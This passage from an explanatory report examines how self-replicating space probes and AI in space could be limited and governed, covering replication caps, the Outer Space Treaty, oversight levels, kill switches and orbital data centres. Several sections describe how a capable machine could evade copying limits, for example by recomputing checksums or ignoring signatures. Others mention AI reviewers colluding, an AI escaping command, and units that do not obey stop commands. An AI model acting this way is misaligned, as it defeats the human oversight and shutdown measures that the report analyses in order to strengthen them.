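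The generation limit is harder to extend to the Galaxy, because a limit low enough to restrict the number of probes would also stop them from crossing it. Twenty-four generations can produce a machine for every star. However, the mathematician Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, assumes that a probe can travel at most 100 light-years before it has to stop and build successors. On that assumption, a line of 24 generations ends within 2,400 light-years of home, and crossing the Galaxy takes about 1,000 generations. A tail of 1,000 cells would permit $3^{1000}$ machines, a number with 478 digits, so it would not restrict the population.

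Barlow's design limits replication by eventually sending most stars probes that cannot build copies of themselves. Its full probes carry exploration robots and a slow assembler, which together build a factory at the new star. The expedition would send full probes to roughly the first million stars. After that, each colony chosen as a "branch node" would send about ten full probes to found the next colonies, and reduced probes without an assembler to all the other stars in its area. The reduced probes would explore, report back and eventually run out of fuel. Barlow estimates that this would cut the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000.

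Having fewer full replications matters because something could go wrong in each one. If one in a trillion produced a dangerous change that escaped detection, 400 billion replications would carry a 33 per cent risk of at least one such change. With 400 million, the risk would be 0.04 per cent. The reduced probes add very little to this risk, since a flipped bit cannot give an assembler to a probe that lacks one.

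Barlow's expansion is also directed from Earth. Each colony reports to the one that founded it and takes instructions from it. Every 100 years, the colonies nearest Earth would ask, "Shall we continue?" If 1,000 years passed without a positive answer, they would tell the rest to build no more self-replicating probes. This resembles an expiry timer only for the nearest colonies, because the others would keep building probes until the order reached them.

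Barlow's probes fly at 1 per cent of the speed of light, so a stop order sent by radio could overtake them. After a million years the outermost colonies would be about 9,000 light-years away, and the order would reach them before they had advanced by another full hop. But about 90 colonies would have to relay it on the way. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing to pass it on, the order would reach the end of a given chain only about 40 per cent of the time, unless neighbouring colonies relayed it by other routes. Builders could instead make every colony stop copying when it no longer heard from the one before it. A broken relay would then halt part of the exploration instead of letting it continue uncontrolled.

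Barlow also suggests deeply embedded caps on the number of probes and generations, and warns that software updates would make the colonies more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses.

### Evasion and omission

A well-designed limit on copying can make a harmful random error extremely unlikely, because random errors are not directed at getting around the limit. This reasoning doesn't apply to a capable machine that is trying to make more copies, or to a builder who never installs the limit. The judgements in the table are based on the designs.

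| Limit | Against random error | Against a machine that tries to evade it | Against a builder who omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central factory | Strong | Strong, unless the machines can build a factory themselves | None |
| Salt and metal cut-offs | Strong | Moderate, because of hoarding and theft | Some, if the builder needs the same suppliers |
| Fixed weights | Strong | Weak, if the machine prints its own circuits | None |
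| No transmission between machines | Fair | Weak, if the machine can build a transmitter | None |
| Codes and checksums | Strong for plans, none for defective parts | Weak | None |
| Shortening tail | Strong with one copy per cut, weaker with two | Weak | None |
| Probes without an assembler | Strong | Fairly strong, unless another machine supplies one | None |

A generation limit can fail, as it does in some cells. Reproductive cells have to keep dividing from one generation of an animal to the next, so they use an enzyme called telomerase to lengthen their telomeres again. Most other cells switch it off, but Ellery notes that it is active in 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours. A self-replicating machine would not need such an enzyme, because it makes a new tail for every copy and so already has the tools and materials to make a longer one.

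Error-correcting codes and checksums do not protect against deliberate change, because a machine that rewrites its plans can also calculate new check bits to match. A digital signature would be harder to get round, because machines could copy the signature on the original plans but could not produce one for altered plans. But the machine that altered the plans would also be responsible for checking the signature, and would have a reason to ignore it.

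Withholding materials or information is a stronger limit, since a machine can't make sodium from something else, however intelligent it is. Freitas and Merkle describe a way of withholding information called the broadcast architecture, in which the machines store no plans and build only by following instructions from a transmitter. Operators can stop the copying by switching the transmitter off. Instructions from Earth would reach the Moon almost at once. At another star, a machine would have to wait years for them or get them from a local transmitter run by another machine. A machine with enough memory could also record the instructions and reuse them after the transmitter is switched off.

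Freitas and Merkle argue that engineers can make replicators "inherently safe", meaning unable to evolve or to compete with living things for resources. Part of their argument is that a machine can copy itself without being able to build anything else, and that mechanical designs are brittle, so most random changes break them. This is convincing for a machine in a closed factory that makes one product. But a probe that has to repair unforeseen damage needs a workshop that can make nearly anything, including parts for a different machine. Brittleness also gives no protection if an onboard AI redesigns the machine on purpose, because the AI can change many parts together so that they still fit.

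Plant breeders have the nearest thing to practical experience. They developed "terminator" systems to keep genetically modified crops from spreading their genes to nearby fields, but Freitas and Merkle report only limited success. A later approach in tobacco adds one gene that stops seeds from sprouting and another that suppresses the first. The modified plants can reproduce among themselves, but crossing one with ordinary tobacco separates the two genes, and the seeds do not grow. Machines could be designed on the same principle, so that they cannot copy themselves without an extra component. However, a builder who wanted no limit could leave out the blocking part.

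Such a builder would soon catch up. A line of machines limited to 13 rounds of copying ends at 1.6 million. A single unlimited machine copying at the same rate would match that number in 13 rounds and triple it in the next. The same thing could happen within a careful builder's own population if one machine lost its limit, because it would keep copying after all the others had stopped.

Some limits apply whether or not the builder wants them. Freitas and Merkle point out that machines can run short of materials, energy, room or speed. If square factories cannot move and each builds copies on the plots beside it, the ones in the middle soon have no free side. In one layout they describe, the number doubles for four rounds and then follows

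$$P(n) = 2n^2 - 6n + 8$$

After 13 rounds of copying there are 268 factories, whereas doubling every round would have produced 8,192. A reckless builder could delay this slowdown by spreading the first machines widely or putting them on wheels.

Freitas and Merkle want national and international law to forbid replicators that are not inherently safe. If individuals or states build them anyway, Freitas and Merkle expect defences similar to those people already have against harmful organisms to work at least as well against the replicators. Their prediction was about machines on Earth, where defenders could be close by. If replicators with no limit on copying tripled in number once a year at Proxima Centauri, they would multiply about 11,000-fold in the 8.48 years before any response from Earth could arrive.

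## Law, licensing and local oversight

A law against unsafe replicators would have to start from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 States have joined, including all the major space powers. Its drafters were thinking of satellites and Moon landings, and it does not mention AI. But its rules on who is responsible for a machine in space apply at Proxima Centauri as well as in Earth orbit.

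### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (United Nations, 2002) makes each State responsible for its "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a company carries them out. A company's activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Under Article VII, a State that launches a space object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch is liable for damage the object does to other States or their people. Under Article VIII, the State that registered the object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it and any personnel.

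"Control" in Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty can mean two things. Long (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and State Responsibility under the Outer Space Treaty*, reads the article as a duty to keep the object under control, which a State would breach if an AI on board escaped its command. The word can also mean legal authority, in which case a State can keep full jurisdiction over a satellite like Galaxy 15 through months when nobody can command it. Long adds that a State could escape the duty by not registering its intelligent spacecraft. However, the Registration Convention obliges its parties to register what they launch, so this loophole mainly helps States that have not joined the convention or that violate it.

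The treaty does not define the "appropriate" State. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) describes a hypothetical satellite that State A operates, with an AI that a company in State B built and maintains, a cloud server in State C and a data centre in State D. Most legal scholars would look first to the State with jurisdiction over the satellite. The report's working group disagreed about which State is responsible for the AI. One member argued that it could be State B, which may be the only one able to supervise the software's maintenance and updates. Others preferred the State that deploys and actually controls the spacecraft. The minority view has some merit for a distant system, because whoever can send an update that the machine accepts can change what it does.

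The Liability Convention of 1972 adds detail to Article VII. If a space object does damage on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight, the launching State normally has to pay even if nobody was at fault. If it damages another spacecraft in space, the victim must show that the State, or persons for whom it is responsible, were at fault. Long argues that no person is at fault for a decision a machine reached through its own learning, and that the mere choice to install an AI cannot count as fault either, since that would hold back the technology. The second argument is weak, because a State that licensed a badly tested system has made an ordinary human mistake, and making it pay need not deter anyone who tests properly.

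The law firm Taylor Wessing warns in *AI in orbit* that if a State cannot meaningfully supervise an opaque AI, claimants will struggle to prove fault and insurers may refuse to cover the mission. *The Normative Challenges of AI in Outer Space* (Pagallo, Bassi and Durante, 2023) suggests borrowing a rule from European recommendations on AI liability. If an operator failed to keep the relevant records, a court would presume whatever the missing records should have shown. This rule would suit distant systems, because their own logs may be the only evidence.

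According to Long, the Convention does not cover damage to the launching State's own nationals or to foreigners involved in certain of the space object's activities. Settlers, the people most likely to die if a habitat's AI failed, might therefore have no claim under it and have to rely on national law.

### Supervising what has already happened

Lawyers have not settled what "continuing supervision" means for a machine that acts before its supervisors can see what it is doing. Martin and Freeland hold that the duty applies to private missions even when they use AI. Long thinks the duty strongly implies that people must oversee or approve at least some of a machine's decisions, but does not say which. Yet Wedenig and Nelson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, list avoiding the delays of control from Earth among the reasons to use AI, and a State that approved every decision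 would bring those delays back.

However, "continuing" supervision need not be continuous. A State could supervise a Mars settlement by reading its records every day, listing the actions that need permission, and stationing an inspector there. In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) doubts that government agencies could practically monitor a Mars settlement all the time, and notes that a private interstellar mission might use technology that few agencies possess. Supervision at Proxima Centauri would be closer to an audit, because any new rule would arrive years after the events that prompted it.

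The supervising state might not last either. The treaty names the Soviet Union as one of three governments that keep its official documents, and the Soviet Union dissolved less than 25 years after signing. A probe launched on the day of signature at a tenth of the speed of light would have been a little over halfway to Proxima Centauri by then. Russia took over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations, but nothing guarantees that every succession will be as orderly. Haqq-Misra says in Universe Today's *The Outer Space Treaty was Signed in 1967* that States are more likely to ignore parts of the treaty once explorers are light years away.

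### What Richards and colleagues propose

*Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence*, a 2023 article by Richards, Cernev and colleagues, contains the most detailed proposals for governing AI in space. It distinguishes four levels of oversight, in descending order of human intervention: "human-in-command", "in-the-loop", "on-the-loop" and "out-of-the-loop", where people do not intervene. A new system would start under close oversight and be given more freedom if it proved consistent and predictable. It would lose some of that freedom when it faced a new kind of decision or a conflict between the mission and human safety. People would always keep at least a medium level of intervention over an AI that controls vital life support, however well it had behaved.

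Richards and colleagues also call for testable fail-safes. A system in trouble might switch to a cautious set of fixed rules or request human guidance, and a kill switch would shut it down completely after a major security breach. Each first use of an intelligent technology would need approval. Independent auditors would regularly check a "living registry" of adequate AI capabilities, and an expert board would advise the UN committee on the peaceful uses of outer space. Richards and colleagues want to build these measures on NASA's existing framework for the ethical use of AI, which they criticise for covering only civilian missions.

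Richards and colleagues do not settle whether the people who intervene should be on Earth or in the settlement, a choice that matters because of the distance. Suppose a supervisor on Earth may veto any action a settlement's AI announces. When Mars is farthest from Earth, the AI would have to wait at least 44 minutes before acting, or the veto could arrive too late. That delay is acceptable for building a new greenhouse but too long for stopping a leak. A complete shutdown would also be dangerous if the compromised system ran the air supply. The paper warns that human oversight is no "silver bullet" for increasingly complex systems.

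### Limits before launch, and who enforces them

Planetary protection is the closest precedent for restricting a mission before it leaves. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires States to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds, and the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, sets standards for this that depend on the destination and on whether a craft will fly past, orbit or land. A Mars lander that is not looking for life may carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces and an average of 300 per square metre. For a craft that searches for life, the limit on the total can fall to 30 spores. Missions to Europa, a moon of Jupiter with an ocean under its ice, must keep the chance of contaminating that ocean below one in 10,000.

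Planetary protection limits on microbes work because engineers can swab a spacecraft, culture the sample and count what grows, but nobody has a way to count dangerous goals in a neural network. Europa's standard allows a one in 10,000 chance of contamination. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an AI's failure rate was that low, testers would need 30,000 simulated missions without a failure. Planetary protection rules are also vaguer for crewed missions, since every astronaut carries trillions of microbes. COSPAR has only general guidelines for crewed missions to Mars, and Haqq-Misra finds no specific requirements for interstellar ones.

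Enforcement is also weak. Most space agencies follow COSPAR's standards, but COSPAR cannot fine anyone or stop a launch. In 2019 the Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive long periods without water. The American foundation that supplied them had not told the lander's operators. Under COSPAR's rules, missions to the Moon need little more than documentation, so the harm was probably slight. But the same kind of concealment would defeat a rule about AI, and a few lines of software would be easier to hide.

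### Approval before launch

Regulators have reason to act early because they can examine a probe in a workshop, demand more tests or refuse permission, but lose most of these powers once the probe has left. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty already requires governments to authorise private missions, so they could add conditions about AI without a new treaty. A licence for a settlement might require the operator to run trials with delayed messages and show that the stop devices work on the finished system.

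Pagallo and colleagues ask what standard the regulator should apply. They imagine a patient with peritonitis, a life-threatening abdominal infection, on a ship between the Moon and Mars where only a robot can operate. A hospital on Earth might reject that robot because a surgeon would do better, but on the ship the alternative is no operation. They therefore expect some standards in space to be looser than on Earth and others stricter.

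The trouble with approving an AI system before launch is that the system will change afterwards. Unlike spores, software updates can be sent by radio. If a settlement's AI receives an update every month for ten years, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a dangerous fault, the chance of at least one such fault is about 11 per cent. A regulator could require approval for updates too, but it would have to review them quickly, because leaving a security flaw unrepaired may be more dangerous than repairing it hastily.

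### People on the spot who can overrule the AI

Local operators can reach a switch in seconds, but that is a fail-safe only if someone has decided in advance who may overrule the AI, on which matters, and with what physical controls. Richards and colleagues recommend a rulebook for teams of people and AI that covers handovers, conflicts and levels of authority. Split jurisdiction could complicate such a rulebook. The International Space Station has modules from different nations, each under its owner's laws, and a settlement built the same way might have its air plant under one country's jurisdiction and the AI's computers under another's.

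Keeping someone on duty takes a substantial share of a small community's labor. One post staffed around the clock requires 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. If every override needed two people, so that no one could act alone, the post would require more than eight, about a sixth of a settlement of 50. They would also need enough practice working without the AI to know when it was wrong.

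Even well-trained people may hesitate to contradict an AI system that is nearly always right, especially if it supplies the readings they would use to check it. Independent gauges help them check the system but do not stop them from misusing it, since people with the authority to overrule an AI can also use that authority to take control of it.

### Systems that check one another

A settlement could divide the work among several AI systems, so that none could carry out a dangerous order alone. One might plan construction, another control the power supply, and a third check orders for irreversible effects. Different organisations should build and maintain the systems, and none of the systems should be able to alter another. Otherwise, the arrangement would be no more than the computer voting that spacecraft already use.

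When several systems review each order, the rule for combining their judgements affects which orders are blocked. Suppose there are three systems, and each independently blocks 90 per cent of dangerous orders but also 5 per cent of sound ones.

| Rule | Dangerous orders that get through | Sound orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one system can block | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of the three must agree to block | 2.8% | 0.7% |

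The first rule would suit decisions such as launching a self-replicating machine, where wrongly blocking an order only causes a delay. It would suit an air supply poorly, because it would block one sound order in seven. A settlement could use different rules for different equipment.

Both rows assume that the systems make errors independently and do not cooperate. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did cooperate, although their operator had meant to keep them apart. Three reviewers that cooperated in this way would be no better than one, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

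### A hold on the riskiest launches

Sagan and Newman thought that prudent civilisations would never build self-replicating probes. A milder policy is a hold, under which States would refuse to license self-replicating or interstellar launches until the builders met stated conditions. These might include a long trial at a closed site in which the machines stopped copying when told to, or proof that a probe's stop device still worked after the probe had repaired itself. Someone other than the builder would have to judge the results, because otherwise the builder could end the hold whenever it chose.

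Delaying an interstellar launch is less of a setback than it seems. If engineers used a 20-year hold to double a probe's speed from a tenth to a fifth of the speed of light, the later probe would still reach Proxima Centauri first. A delay would be a real loss for factories on the Moon, since their main attraction is rapid growth.

Getting every State to agree is hard. Haqq-Misra expects that any new space treaty will attract too few spacefaring States to matter, and that these States will resist a new authority with power over them. The Moon Agreement of 1979 supports this expectation, since no State able to launch its own spacecraft has ratified it. Amending the Outer Space Treaty would not solve the problem, because an amendment binds only the States that accept it. A State can also withdraw from the treaty on one year's notice. Article IX requires States to consult before an activity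 that could cause "potentially harmful interference" with others, but it gives no State a veto.

Haqq-Misra thinks new rules are more likely to come from national laws, contracts and industry habits. The few countries able to launch such machines could begin a hold this way. It would not stop a determined government, and for self-replicating machines, one exception might be enough to defeat its purpose. But it would still reduce careless attempts, which makes it worth having as long as nobody mistakes it for a guarantee.

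The definition of self-replication would also cause disputes. A factory that imports only its chips is not fully self-replicating, but one more improvement might make it so. A hold would therefore need to cover machines that are well short of copying themselves completely.

### A stop over people's air and power

Approval and holds apply before anyone has moved to Mars, but a stop that Earth can use afterwards is also a means of ruling the people who live there. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has written about this kind of danger since *An Essay on Extraterrestrial Liberty* (2008). No government on Earth can cut off the air, but in a settlement some organisation has to make the oxygen everyone breathes. Safety requires strict rules and close monitoring, which a ruler could also use to suppress dissent and to justify doing so. People who object cannot easily leave. Cockell concludes that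 conditions in space make tyranny easier, and that settlers will have to build protections for liberty into their institutions.

If a government on Earth could shut off a settlement's air and power, it could coerce the settlers with the threat alone, and a shutdown would not endanger its own air supply. For example, if the settlers refused to pay a tax, Earth could remind them that their life-support permit was about to expire. If life support stopped automatically when the permit expired, Earth could cut it off by not renewing the permit, and the settlers might then have about a week of breathable air. The Outer Space Treaty could strengthen Earth's position. Article VIII gives the registry State jurisdiction over personnel, and Article II makes it hard for settlers to found their own State because it forbids national claims to territory.

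Letting Earth shut off a settlement's air and power would add a great deal of coercion but little safety beyond what other measures provide. Supporters could answer that a rogue AI might gain the same control over the settlers, who would then want someone on Earth able to intervene. But cutting off the air would kill the settlers, and threatening to do so would not influence an AI that was indifferent to them. If the AI threatened other worlds, Earth could refuse its transmissions and keep control over launch vehicles and self-replicating machines.

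A stop limited to mines, factories and the main AI is easier to defend. A settlement that cannot make spare parts would still have to give in eventually, but it would have months to negotiate instead of a week. Earth and an elected local body could both have to agree before stopping anything the settlement needs in the long run, while the local body could stop the AI alone in an emergency. Earth would then lose the power to act against a local government that had allied itself with a dangerous AI, but the settlers may reasonably think that loss of safety worth accepting.

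Moving all political authority to Mars would not remove Cockell's worry, because local rulers could also cut off the air. Spreading oxygen production among many independent plants would make this harder for rulers on either planet. It would also limit what a single faulty or rogue AI could do, but it would require more equipment and maintenance.

### Data centres in orbit

The closest current test of these arrangements is in Earth orbit. In May 2025 China launched 12 satellites for an orbital computing network, and that November the American company Starcloud launched one carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip that AI developers use in data centres. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio use in the United States, approved a far larger plan, under which SpaceX may launch up to a million satellites for a solar-powered constellation called Starmind (L.A.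 Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). About 17,000 satellites are operating now. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) reports that a similar request from Blue Origin is still pending.

TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world* describes a 15-year licence that allows SpaceX to use radio only for backup connections and emergency telemetry, tracking and command. The satellites would normally communicate by laser. They would orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, and SpaceX must file more documents before using orbits outside the debris conditions that the FCC has already accepted.

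Objectors warned of collisions, satellites that fail to leave orbit at the end of their lives, and debris hurting people on the ground. SpaceX promised to put new satellites in low orbits first and raise them only once they were working. This is a sensible fail-safe, because air drag removes a dead satellite from a low orbit much sooner than from a high one. The reported conditions cover radio interference, debris and deadlines. None of these conditions limits what the AI may do or requires an independent way to stop it.

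In practice, SpaceX would switch the satellites off by sending commands, and the FCC or a court could order it to do so. The United States has many ways to enforce such an order because the company has staff, offices and ground stations on Earth. GCSP's *OuterSpace and AI* (2026), an opinion article by Nayef Al-Rodhan, warns that infrastructure in space may escape meaningful oversight because it lies beyond territorial jurisdiction. For Starmind, that overstates the legal gap, since Article VIII would give the United States jurisdiction over satellites on its registry. Inspection is a better reason for concern. Haqq-Misra reads the treaty's right to visit other States' installations as covering space stations, but Article XII mentions only installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

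On the ground, a power company can cut off a data centre's electricity if the operator cannot or will not shut down the computers, but each Starmind satellite would generate its own electricity, up to 250 kilowatts at peak, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. If one satellite in a thousand failed to shut down on command, a full constellation of one million would still have 1,000 running, with a combined peak of 250 megawatts. Operators could cut those satellites' links to Earth, which would keep most harm from spreading but would not stop the computing.

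A radio signal can reach a satellite a few hundred kilometres overhead and return in less than a hundredth of a second, so the number of satellites limits human supervision more than signal delay does. In Kratos' *Constellations Podcast Episode 239*, Jesus Bernal describes a "supervision gap" when thousands of satellites make decisions faster than people can review them. Checking each of a million satellites for one minute a day would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts. Supervision would have to rely on other software, even this close to Earth.

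People who live near planned data centres on Earth can object to them, and CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict them in the 2026 midterm elections. Data centres in orbit have no local residents who could vote to restrict them. The FCC received more than 1,500 public comments on SpaceX's request, but it rejected the petitions to deny it.

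The licence also discourages SpaceX from pausing for safety reasons. The company has to operate its first satellite by 25 November 2033, a tenth of the constellation by 2035, half by 2038 and all of it by 25 November 2040, or risk losing the authorisation. Such deadlines stop companies from hoarding unused radio frequencies, but they penalise an operator that pauses to investigate a fault. A regulator could suspend the deadlines during a safety investigation. It could also require each new batch of satellites to show that it obeys a stop command before the next batch launches, though a radio regulator may not have the authority to require such a test. If Congress wanted to give an agency that authority before the first launch, it might not have long, because SpaceX expects to begin launching as early as 2028.
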